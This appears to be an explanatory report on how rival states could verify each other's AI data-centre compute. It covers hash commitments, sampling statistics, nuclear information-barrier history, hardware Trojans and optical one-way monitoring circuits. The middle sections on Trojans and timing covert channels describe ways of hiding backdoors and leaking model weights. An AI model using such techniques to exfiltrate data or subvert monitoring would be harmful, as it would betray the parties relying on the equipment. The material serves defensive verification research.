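# Verifying AI compute between rival states with one-sided trusted computers and analog controls

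## The problem of checking a rival's data centre

Compute verification is the practice of checking, from outside, what a party does with the computers that train and run its artificial intelligence (AI) models. Rival states could use it to check an agreement under which each side declares its AI data centres and runs only models from a jointly drawn-up list in them. This is one of several sample rules for a deal between the United States, China and others in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The rule would cover models that their owner runs only for internal purposes, and a model might be approved by passing a standard set of tests.

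No such agreement exists. In September 2026 the United States and China did agree to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) gives November 2026 as the deadline for the next exchange. The two countries have not agreed to let each other's inspectors into data centres.

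A promise would probably not satisfy either side. A state that restrains its own AI industry while its rival does not falls behind and may gain little safety, since the rival's systems can still cause an accident or arm terrorists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives this as the main reason why agreements on AI may depend on verification. When US Vice President JD Vance was asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might carry on. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would prefer joint restraint but neither can safely go first. They also point out that new methods of verifying missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces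 Treaty of 1987 possible.

Spying alone is not enough to check a rival's data centre. Satellites can find a large one and give some idea of its power supply, but they cannot see which model is running inside. Questioning the rival's public chatbots would not help much either, because the deployments that matter most may never be public. Even honest totals of the computation used would not reveal a forbidden model, because a listed model of the same size can use just as much. Cankaya therefore wants evidence detailed enough to identify each workload, and he asks readers whether this is attempting too much.

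### The parties and what they rely on

The *prover* is the party that owns the monitored data centre and claims to follow the rules. The *verifier* is the rival party that wants independent evidence of this. Both terms come from computer security, and under a mutual agreement each state would be prover at home and verifier abroad. Cankaya assumes, as a worst case, that the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, so the verifier cannot rely on an honest chip maker or cloud firm to report cheating. He assumes the verifier is a similar alliance that would like to use the inspection to steal. The data centre holds tens or hundreds of thousands of *accelerators*, chips specialised for AI computation such as graphics processors (GPUs).

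Each party also has a *trusted computing base* (TCB): the hardware and software that must work correctly for that party's security to hold. Anything outside the TCB can fail or turn hostile without breaking that security. A mutual TCB would be a device that both parties rely on, so both would have to believe that nobody had hidden anything in it. Rival states are unlikely to believe that about a modern chip, for reasons given in the next section. A *unilateral TCB* needs only one party's trust. That party builds it and relies on it, and the other party treats it as possibly hostile. The designs in this report give each side its own small trusted computer and connect the two through analog parts that both sides can inspect, such as glass fibre splitters. Cankaya's version is a proposal, and many of its parts still have to be engineered.

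A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string, its hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different record with the same hash. Handing over the hash is therefore a *commitment* to the record, because the sender can't later substitute a different one. In Cankaya's system, devices in the data centre hash the network traffic and send the verifier only the hashes, while the prover keeps the traffic. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the prover must produce the matching records inside a sealed facility on the prover's own premises.

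A plain hash conceals a record only if the record is hard to guess. Someone who suspects that a record is one of a thousand known sentences can hash all thousand and check for a match. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) addresses this by mixing a secret random value, called a salt, into each record before hashing.

### Two opposed fears

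The verifier fears forged evidence because the prover controls the building, the power, the staff and the accelerators. The prover could run a forbidden model and log it as an approved one, or leave the run out of the log. If the verifier installs its own device to keep the log accurate, the prover may try to corrupt the device. That is harder than breaking it, because a broken device stops sending hashes and the verifier would notice. As Cankaya observes, the prover would have to make the corrupted device keep producing hashes that pass later checks.

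The prover fears theft. A rival who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, effectively has the model without paying to train it. The computers that hold the weights also hold training data, source code and customers' private messages. A device that fingerprints all the traffic must first read it, so it would be very useful to a spy.

A sealed box built by the verifier gives good evidence, but it may leak the prover's secrets. If the prover builds the box instead, its secrets are safe, but the verifier can't rely on it as proof. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency–security tradeoff and regard it as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they study. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) turns this tradeoff into two requirements for a device on the data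 centre's outside links. The prover must be unable to hide significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic. The verifier must receive only hashes, and the prover must be able to confirm this for itself.

### Deterrence in place of perfect security

The designs aim to deter violations through the risk of detection, because physically preventing every violation in a building that the suspect owns looks hopeless. This aim comes from cryptography, where researchers had long worked with two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees, while a malicious party may do anything. Protection against malicious parties was possible in principle but too slow for most purposes. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell proposed an opponent in between, the *covert adversary*, which will cheat by any available means, but only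 if it expects to stay undetected. They thought this was a fair description of behaviour in much of business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure brings embarrassment and a damaged reputation.

The definition guarantees that honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. The basic protocol lets two parties compute a joint result from private inputs. One party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it, which gives ε = 1/2. Using ten copies raises ε to 9/10. A cheat who escapes detection may still learn the other side's secrets.

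Whether a given chance is enough depends on the stakes. Cankaya, applying the model to states, puts the condition this way:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

Karamuk and colleagues derive a similar rule for audits of private datasets. A cheat gains G if it escapes and loses R if the auditor catches it, which happens with probability P. Cheating then returns (1 − P)G − PR on average, so honesty is at least as good when P ≥ G/(G + R). If the auditor catches one cheat in ten, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain, and if it catches one in twenty, at least nineteen times.

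The shift helps the defender a good deal, because a covert adversary must succeed every time, while an attacker who does not mind exposure can try something new every day until it works. Several cheap, imperfect checks layered together may therefore deter a covert adversary. Cankaya concedes, however, that the adversary can build a replica of the monitoring system, rehearse there in secret, and bring to the real site only the attacks that worked.

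The model suits a state that wants the agreement to last, either because it values the rival's restraint or because it fears the consequences of exposure. It suits a state preparing to leave much less well, because that state would lose only a deal it already plans to abandon. Monitoring can then give the other side some warning but does little to restrain the state that is leaving. Theft is also hard to fit into the model, because a verifier that smuggles out a rival's weights still has them after being caught, whereas in the calculation above a cheat who is caught gains nothing.

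Deniability also makes being caught less damaging, because the prover can blame an anomaly on a malfunction. A hash may fail to match because the prover cheated or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. But if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

Somebody also has to impose the penalty. The textbook account in *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) says that, in practice, the penalty's deterrent effect is an assumption. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers events up to detection but does not specify the response. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, including matching the non-compliance, sanctions, export controls, and cyber or military attack, nearly all of which would hurt the state that uses them. Engineers can work on P, but no device in a data centre can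 determine how large R is.

### How many checks are enough

Checking every record would mean repeating a large part of the prover's computing. The designs check a random sample instead. If a share *p* of the records hides a violation, one randomly chosen record is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

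P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records were misreported, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting, regardless of the data centre's size or how much traffic it handles.

Suppose a verifier makes 300 checks and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of the records were false, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the verifier can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the records are false. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean checks give a 95% upper bound of 3/*n* on the share of false records.

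| Share of records that hide a violation | The same share of 200,000 accelerators | Chance that 300 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | almost 100% | about 30 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 3% | about 30,000 |

Small violations can take days to detect. At 300 checks a day, the verifier has only a 26% chance of catching a 0.1% violation on a given day. Over ten days it makes 3,000 checks and the chance rises to 95%, provided that the cheating continues for all ten. If the cheating lasts only one day, the chance stays at 26% unless the verifier later checks more records from that day, which it can do for as long as the prover has to store them.

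A small percentage of a fleet this large can also be many accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues base their estimates on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If records are spread evenly over the machines, a bound of 0.1% still leaves room for 200 accelerators, and a bound of 1% leaves room for 2,000. Baker and colleagues count AI work as large-scale when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, so 2,000 accelerators are at the edge of what they aim to control. Two hundred are well below it, and a covert project that used them for a month would face 9,000 checks and almost certainly be discovered. A short but important piece of work would be harder to detect. Cankaya asks how much covert computing would defeat an agreement but does not answer the question.

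All these figures hold only if the records are complete. Sampling can reveal false entries among the committed records, but it cannot detect work that was never recorded. Karamuk and colleagues note that election audits have the same limit, because drawing ballots at random does not show that every ballot is in the box. A separate audit has to establish that. For a data centre, something other than sampling must show that all traffic passes through the recording device and that there are no other, hidden data centres.

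The prover must also be unable to predict the sample, so it has to commit to its records before anyone chooses which to open. Otherwise it could fix only the chosen ones. It must also be unable to discard an unlucky draw. In the dataset audits that Karamuk and colleagues study, a party with a 10% risk of detection per draw could secretly make five draws and present the best. The penalty needed to deter it then rises from nine times the gain to 99,999 times. For the same reason, a record that the prover cannot produce when challenged should count as a failed check, whatever the reason given.

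Finally, the formula assumes that checks make no errors. If each check misses a random half of the violations it examines, the effect is the same as halving *p*. The probability that 3,000 checks find a 0.1% violation then falls from 95% to 78%. But misses may well not be random. A disguise that gets past the checking software once will get past it every time, so extra samples won't help until somebody improves the software. False alarms are also a problem. If technical faults cause one in a thousand checks of an honest prover's records to fail, the verifier will see a failure on 26% of days, exactly as often as with a prover that cheats in 0.1% of its records.

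### The surveys behind the designs

Three broad surveys from 2024 and 2025 set out what such verification should achieve. The RAND paper by Baker and colleagues divides the task into confirming that declared uses of AI chips are truthful and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. It describes six largely independent layers of evidence, from security features inside the chips to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and warns that a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. The Oxford survey by Harack and colleagues concludes that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. MIRI's survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), finds that most of the technical methods still need years of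 research, and suggests that physical inspection could often replace them. All three surveys give an important role to hardware or whole computing facilities that both sides would trust. Designs with one-sided trusted computers try to achieve much the same aims without a shared processor.

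## Why a chip trusted by both sides is hard to make

Since the late 1980s, nuclear arms control researchers have tried to build a computer for inspecting warheads that two rival states could both trust. A treaty that limits warheads, as opposed to missiles, may require inspectors to confirm that an object sent for dismantlement is a real warhead. Its radiation can show this, because the number of gamma rays at each energy (the gamma spectrum) depends on the isotopes, mass and shape of the material inside. But the same spectrum would help a rival work out the weapon's design.

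An *information barrier* is a measuring system that analyses radiation internally and displays only a pass or a fail. Kütt and Glaser (2019) describe two versions in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. An attribute system tests properties that the parties have negotiated, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. A template system compares the object with a recording of a reference warhead, which inspectors might pick at random from a missile. The template is secret, so someone has to store it safely.

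In a warhead inspection, the host state, which owns the warhead, worries that the measuring device will leak the warhead's spectrum to the inspector, through either a hidden transmitter or an innocent malfunction. The inspector worries that the result is rigged. According to Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine report a pass whenever it wants. It is hard to satisfy both parties because the inspector may want to take the device apart after the measurement, but by then the device has handled secret data and the host has good reason to keep it. In a data centre, the prover is in the host's position and the verifier is in the inspector's.

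### Three decades of information barriers

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States developed one of the earliest devices, the Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET). *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a commercial germanium detector connected to a custom circuit board with no operating system. All the board's memory sat on four removable cards. Three held the program, check data from the inspecting side, and the host's template. The fourth was working memory that lost its contents when the power went off. Before running each word of the program, the board compared it with the inspectors' check data and halted if the two disagreed. Both sides could also compile the agreed source code separately and compare the results byte by byte.

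The same study records what a Russian team, led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics, thought could go wrong with such a system. A memory chip might look like a capacitor. A concealed battery might power a transmitter. The host might irradiate the detector through a wall, or put a radioactive label on the object to signal the software to give a false pass. Some of these tricks are easy to counter. For example, an inspector can find a hidden battery by measuring the voltage with the power off. The team was less sure about detecting unintended circuits inside the computer and left that for later work.

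American agencies used CIVET on warheads and components in exercises and demonstrations, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999). The Russian institute studied it for ideas that Russia might use in its own systems, but that did not amount to accepting CIVET for inspections.

Sandia National Laboratories, also American, built the best-known template device, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). It has two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure and a cheaper sodium-iodide detector, which can take a measurement in minutes, while attribute systems may need hours. Early versions left a commercial signal analyser outside the enclosure. Sandia later replaced it with a custom analyser inside, built with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture.

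Princeton researchers built the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX) in 2015 around a small commercial computer board, the Red Pitaya. Its parts cost $700, according to *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, 2021). In 50 one-minute tests of each setup, the device could tell a cobalt source alone from the same source with a little caesium nearby. The team meant it as a cheap platform for other researchers to attack and improve, not for use in real inspections. The board's design was not open, though the software was.

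| Device | Builder | Main processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven | Intel 80186, with FPGAs | 6–25 MHz | none |
| TRIS | Sandia | 586-class PC processor | 133 MHz in the later version | ROM-DOS |
| IBX | Princeton | Xilinx Zynq (two ARM cores and an FPGA) | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | Princeton | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe's built-in software |

With IBX II, Kütt and Glaser went back to the 1970s. The 6502 processor in an Apple IIe home computer has 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped every one of them. It is too weak to hide elaborate cheating software. It would also have taken remarkable foresight to plant a backdoor in it for a warhead detector that nobody had yet imagined. The program sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the count *M* in each with the template's count *T*:

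χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

In the tests, an object passed if the sum stayed below 100, and this threshold separated all 150 measurements of a valid object from 150 of an invalid one. However, manufacturers still produce the 6502, so a party would have to confirm that the chip is an old one and not a doctored copy. Kütt and Glaser leave this to future work and suggest X-ray microscopy or evidence of the chip's age.

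Kütt and Glaser found in 2019 that no host had yet let an information barrier measure classified objects while the inspector also had high confidence in the answer. Cankaya wrote in 2026 that the field has failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal single-purpose chips. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Some researchers have given up on electronics altogether. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), sent neutrons through objects into detectors with no electronic parts, and could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

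Vintage chips would not help much in a data centre, because there is far too much data. IBX II handles about 2,000 gamma rays a second and keeps one byte for each. A single network link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, or 12.5 billion bytes, which is about six million times what IBX II keeps. A 6502 would have to process 12,500 bytes every clock cycle. Only a modern chip is fast enough, and modern chips are much harder to inspect.

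### What a modern chip can hide

A *hardware Trojan* is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It can lie dormant until a particular signal arrives, so ordinary testing may never trigger it. Software updates cannot remove it. Most firms that design advanced chips send a layout file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Anyone who can alter the file, the masks that print the pattern, or the manufacturing process may be able to insert a Trojan.

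Inspectors can look for a Trojan under a scanning electron microscope, but they have to grind or etch the chip away. Among non-destructive methods, X-ray imaging has so far required a particle accelerator to reach the necessary resolution, and infrared imaging is too coarse. For CIVET, Vanier and colleagues proposed choosing the installed parts at random from a large batch and destroying others from the same batch to inspect them. Suppose a supplier delivers 100 identical chips, and the other side installs one at random and takes the other 99 apart. A Trojan escapes detection only if the supplier rigged exactly one chip and that chip is the one installed, which has a 1 in 100 chance. This is affordable for a few monitoring devices, but hardly for 200,000 accelerators. It also assumes that the examiners would recognise a rigged chip.

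Microscope images may not reveal that a chip has been tampered with. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied images of four chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Designers assemble such chips from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform one small logical operation. In all four chips, the researchers found pairs of cells that do different things but look identical or nearly identical in the images. Most pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that flips it. By swapping such cells, the researchers were able to build a backdoor into a small open-source processor that would let an attacker gain higher privileges and would not show up in the microscope images.

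Designers can close that hole fairly easily by identifying the look-alike cells in advance and avoiding them, which has few drawbacks. But the study favoured the defender by assuming that the original design was honest and that the attacker could only swap one standard cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues say no practical defence is feasible against an attacker with almost no restrictions, and a state that controls a factory comes close to being one. The smallest features were also markedly the most vulnerable, which is a bad sign for leading AI chips, whose features are smaller still.

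Changes to *dopants* are even harder to find. Dopants are traces of other elements that manufacturers implant in silicon to give each transistor its electrical behaviour. By changing them, a factory can make a circuit misbehave without adding a gate or moving a wire. It might, for instance, weaken a random-number generator so that an insider can guess the output. A prover who could do that to the verifier's device could predict which records the verifier will check. Cankaya calls these Trojans nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy. That may be slightly too strong, since Dorschel and colleagues mention microscope methods that make dopants visible. However, they expect uniform images of a whole chip to be costly and difficult to obtain.

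*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford study, examined attacks from design through manufacture and found that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues, who cite the study in support of their own design, take this finding to be about highly capable adversaries. They list attacks from the study, including malicious circuit blocks licensed from another firm, dopant changes, and replacing a whole piece of silicon inside the chip's package.

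Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the most effort on the chips where an attack would do the most harm. Neutral third parties would do the checking, and manufacturers would share data in ways that protect their secrets. The aim is to make trust in hardware measurable, even between geopolitical competitors. This could work if rivals are willing to accept a small, estimated risk, but the risk is hard to estimate because it includes attacks that the other side has kept secret.

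### The case for shared hardware

Security features on chips are already common. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) points out that iPhones use them to block unauthorised apps and that Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a closed-off part of a processor in which a program can run without the machine's owner reading or altering it. The processor can also sign a statement of which program it is running, called an *attestation*. If rival states could trust these attestations, a verifier could use them to check what each accelerator was running.

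*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) explains that the security of today's TEEs depends on the manufacturer being honest and on nobody with physical access attacking the chip. Neither assumption is safe between rival states, because the prover has the chip in its own building and the manufacturer may answer to one of the two governments. Cankaya doubts that states will trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone their own. Before a rival could accept attestation, it would need a chip that resists attacks by a state laboratory and a way to check the circuits and keys without relying on the manufacturer's claims. These requirements include the unsolved inspection problem, so it is hard to predict when they will be met.

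Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put less trust in the accelerator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a separate "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all the instructions and data going in and out. For example, it could count the chip's arithmetic operations to check a limit on training. Its designers recommend basing it on open-source security chips so that both sides could read the plans. There would also be much less to inspect than in an Nvidia H100 accelerator, which has 80 billion transistors.

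It would still be a mutual TCB, because both sides would need to believe that the factory had followed the published plans and that the enclosure would survive years in the prover's hands. The guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and Ansari notes that nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip down. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would therefore be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That estimate covers building and selling the chips but does not include the time needed to persuade a rival that they have not been compromised.

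Waiting for such hardware might still be worthwhile, because it would have other uses. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple expect it to let data centres prove to customers that nobody has tampered with their workloads, and to let countries export AI chips while keeping some control over their use. They want a public research programme to develop it. If buyers want these features anyway, much of the development could happen before any treaty exists.

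Ansari also argues that hardware that reliably shows signs of tampering would be enough for a treaty, even if it isn't tamper-proof. He thinks such hardware is enough in inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a good argument against an adversary trying to cheat in secret, because an opened enclosure would be strong evidence of cheating. But a seal can only show that nobody has opened the box since it was sealed, so it would not reveal a Trojan inserted at the factory. A rival would first want evidence that the chip was clean when it went into the box, for instance from destructive tests of randomly selected chips, and then secure custody of the device. Seals are available now, but getting the evidence about the chip could take years.

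### Trust on one side only

Cankaya recommends that researchers strongly de-prioritise general-purpose processors and AI accelerators meant to be trusted by both sides. In his system, optical parts let each side check what the other's device sends out, so each side only has to convince its own experts that its TCB is sound. It can use secret inspection methods and vetted staff without having to show the rival how it reached its conclusion.

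His rule is that a party should distrust any information-processing chip that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. The party should also distrust software that was not written at home, unless it is open to *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every possible input.

Testing cannot give that assurance, because even a circuit that only compares two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, too many to try. A proof covers all of them, but it applies only to the design. If the factory changes the dopants, the chip behaves differently from the design that was proved correct, so domestic manufacture matters as well.

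Formal verification is practical only for small systems, so the TCB has to be very simple. Cankaya would have it compare bits, manage slots in memory, read file headers and check signatures. Heavy work, such as rerunning an AI model to check whether it produces the recorded output, would go to ordinary, untrusted accelerators. The TCB would send them the inputs but withhold the prover's claimed output and compare the results itself, so a compromised accelerator would not have the answer it needed to fake.

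Even so, the standard is unfinished, and Cankaya asks his readers what would make hardware secure for one side against attacks such as rowhammer, in which a program flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. Making a chip at home does not rule out spies either. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, the security expert Hicks calls it unrealistic to assume that a US foundry would be free of infiltration. The same article warns that chip makers license circuit blocks from other firms without knowing much about how secure those blocks are.

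### Could the United States and China each build one?

Neither country comes close to making leading AI chips entirely at home. Making semiconductors can take more than a thousand steps and up to 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the parts of an AI accelerator, and *How to Catch a GPU* finds no current alternative of similar scale or yield. *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry*, written for the British government by the Council for Science and Technology, estimates that a new factory for leading-edge chips costs about $20 billion. However, neither side has to trust the accelerators in Cankaya's design.

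A circuit that compares bits can use much older technology. The United States has Intel, which still runs its own factories, and China's largest foundry, SMIC, has long made chips on older processes in large volumes. Both countries could therefore probably make the simplest TCBs at home, though the factories use imported machines and materials.

China's weak point is probably design software. Engineers cannot lay out a modern chip without it, and the two suppliers that the British council names, Cadence and Synopsys, are American. A subverted design tool could insert a Trojan into a design before it reached a Chinese factory. Replacing the tools is slow for advanced chips because the software, cell libraries and factory process have to be qualified together, but it should be easier for a circuit small enough for engineers to check by other means. American export controls also restrict China's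 access to the most advanced chipmaking machines, but a simple TCB does not need them.

The United States has the design firms but sends much of its production abroad. AMD, which owns the leading FPGA maker Xilinx, has no factories of its own. Read literally, Cankaya's rule excludes an American FPGA made in a Taiwanese foundry, though an American agency might well prefer that chip to any Chinese one. The US government would have to use a domestic foundry or decide that an ally's is good enough.

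Devices that read fast network traffic are a harder case for both. The receiver that turns light from a fibre into bits contains a complex signal processor, and Cankaya concedes that securing the supply chain for such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one side's security agencies need to trust them. He also wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months, built mostly from off-the-shelf parts. The two are hard to reconcile unless the years of work come before the treaty or each side accepts some foreign chips.

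As a partial solution, he suggests building each monitoring device from several minimal processors with separate supply chains and comparing their outputs. A Trojan in one processor would then make its output differ from the others, unless the attacker had corrupted them in the same way. For a state that cannot make every part at home, this may be the more realistic standard.

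## Optical parts that let each side check the other's device

A verifier might install its own device in the prover's building to read confidential traffic, compute a 256-bit hash of it, and send back only the hash. The verifier relies on this device, but the prover has to assume it is a spying tool. The hash is far too short to hold a model's weights, but it is the same length as a common kind of encryption key. If the verifier had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights, the device could send the key in place of the hash, and the verifier could then decrypt them.

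The verifier may later send the same 256-bit hash back into the building to challenge a record. Cankaya describes three optical circuits for traffic in both directions. *Controlled input* lets challenges in, the *output cross-check* lets the prover compare outgoing messages with its own results, and *sanitised output* removes signals hidden in the light. The circuits are still a proposal. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* reports a Python simulation of a monitoring device built on the same principle, but no hardware.

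### Splitters, isolators and one-way ports

Data travels through an optical fibre as pulses of light in a thin glass core. A *splitter* divides the light between two fibres, so two receivers get the same pulses at almost the same moment. The simplest kind, the fused biconical taper, consists of two fibres melted together and stretched until light leaks from one core into the other. Other splitters are small glass chips with etched channels. Neither kind contains transistors or software. At data centre speeds, a tap on a copper cable needs an electronic chip, because it has to digitise the signal before copying it.

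Making the copy takes some light from the main fibre. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* gives the loss in decibels as −10 log₁₀(*f*), where *f* is the fraction of the light that continues down the fibre. With an even split, each branch loses 3 decibels. With a 90/10 split, the main fibre loses only about 0.5 decibels, but the observer gets a tenth of the light. That is borderline on a 400-gigabit link, where a sensitive receiver would get between 0.3 decibels too little and 2.7 decibels more than it needs, depending on the laser. The link for hashes can be slower and purpose-built, so its designers can split the light evenly.

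Splitters also carry light in reverse, according to *Optical splitter*, a reference page from the Fiber Optic Association. If the prover connected a laser instead of a detector to its observation fibre, it could shine light back into the verifier's device. An *optical isolator* prevents this by letting light through in only one direction. Engineers normally use isolators to protect lasers from reflections.

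In a basic optical isolator, a polarising filter admits light that vibrates in one plane, a crystal inside a magnet turns that plane by 45 degrees, and a second filter at the matching angle lets the light out. The crystal turns the plane of returning light another 45 degrees in the same direction instead of undoing the first turn. That leaves the plane at a right angle to the one the first filter admits, so the filter blocks the light.

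The angle depends on the wavelength. A crystal cut for light of 1,310 nanometres turns light of 1,550 nanometres by less than 45 degrees, so some of it gets back through. Cankaya therefore adds a cruder precaution for one-way links, which is to give the sending port only a laser and the receiving port only a detector, where an ordinary network port has both. The receiving end then couldn't send light at any wavelength.

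Both sides can inspect these parts, since they only have to establish that the parts contain no logic. A microscope is enough for bare fused fibre. But commercial splitters come in opaque housings that could conceal a small circuit or an extra fibre, and measuring the light going in and out would not always reveal it. A hidden branch that takes 1% of the light reduces the signal by 0.04 decibels, less than the 0.05 that Cankaya allows for one ordinary splice. An isolator is easier to test on the spot, because inspectors can shine light into the wrong end at many wavelengths and see what comes out.

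If a thorough inspection would destroy the part, Cankaya wants it to be hot-swappable, so that inspectors can remove it on short notice and take it to a laboratory. The prover can let the verifier take a splitter away because glass, unlike a warhead computer that has handled secret data, retains none of the data that passed through it. Inspectors can verify only the parts they take to the laboratory, so someone still has to make sure that nobody swaps the others between inspections.

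### Controlled input

A challenge starts at the verifier's laser, passes through an isolator, and ends at a detector inside the sealed facility where the parties examine records. The prover can read the challenge on the way, which does no harm because the prover needs to know which record to produce. But the equipment that receives the challenge also handles the prover's plaintext, which could leak back to the verifier along the same fibre.

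Here the isolator and the missing laser prevent a leak, and the prover puts a splitter on each side of the isolator to detect attempts. Each splitter has two fibres at each end, so light travelling backwards comes out of a fibre that normally stays dark. The prover doesn't need to decode this light, because any light there is a sign of trouble. Light at the splitter nearer the receiving equipment would reveal an attempt even if the isolator had blocked it. Light at the splitter on the verifier's side would mean that some had got past the isolator, and by then it would be too late to stop it.

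The prover relies on this whole circuit, but the verifier relies on very little of it. If the prover blocked a challenge or swapped it for an easier one, the verifier would see either no result or the wrong hash, because the result that leaves the facility identifies the hash that was challenged.

### The output cross-check

The verifier's device sends the hash into a splitter, which sends one copy to the prover and the other towards the verifier. The prover has its own copy of the traffic and knows the agreed rule for cutting it into records, so it can compute the same 256-bit hash and compare the two. If the device changes even one bit, they won't match. The device doesn't attach a timestamp, because the prover can't check the last digits of a precise time, and those digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, each side records for itself when the hash arrives.

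For this check, the prover relies on the splitter and on its own hashing computer. The verifier relies on an isolator in the prover's branch, which stops the prover from sending light back and disturbing the message.

The check reveals a leak but can't prevent one. If the message contains the stolen key instead of a hash, the verifier has the key by the time the prover notices. Changing the key afterwards doesn't protect a copy of the weights that has already left the building.

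The comparison also covers only the bits. A dishonest device could send a correct hash and put a second message into the polarisation or phase of the light, or send it on a wavelength that the prover's receiver does not register. It could also encode information by varying the gaps between messages. Cankaya quotes a maximum of 81,913 bits a second for this method on an ordinary link running at one gigabit a second with 1,518-byte packets, or one bit per packet.

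Cankaya and colleagues assume that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sends out up to 200 million packets a second. In one example, they compute a hash for every 150 packets, which gives up to about 1.3 million hashes a second. If the timing of each hash could carry one hidden bit, the device could leak a terabyte of weights in about ten weeks, even if every hash passed the prover's check.

A device that could choose the order of the messages could also leak a key without altering any hash, because there are more ways to arrange 58 different hashes than there are 256-bit keys. Cankaya would close this gap by keeping the hashes in the order of the original traffic and delivering them in batches at fixed intervals.

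Even a correctly computed hash can reveal a short record, because the verifier can guess the record and check whether the hashes match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip testing 200 trillion hashes a second could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than about seven tokens (words or pieces of words) within a month. The prover can prevent this by using longer records or including unpredictable details, such as the time of the response. The verifier can also estimate the data centre's traffic from the number of hashes, unless the prover pads the traffic to hide it.

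### Sanitised output

Cankaya's *Part III* relied on the splitter in its main design to guard against misuse of the hash link, but warned in a footnote that changes in light or timing might still be dangerous there. An appendix added a prover-controlled stage that re-sends every message. In the later paper by Cankaya and colleagues, this stage is part of the device.

This part converts light to electricity and back. The verifier's signal ends at a detector, which produces a current that depends on the brightness of the light. A circuit reads the current at regular intervals and records a 0 or a 1. The prover's laser then sends those bits on as new pulses. No glass path connects the verifier's laser to the outside, so the polarisation, phase and small brightness variations of its light stop at the detector. The prover also decides when to send the pulses, which removes any pattern in the verifier's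 timing.

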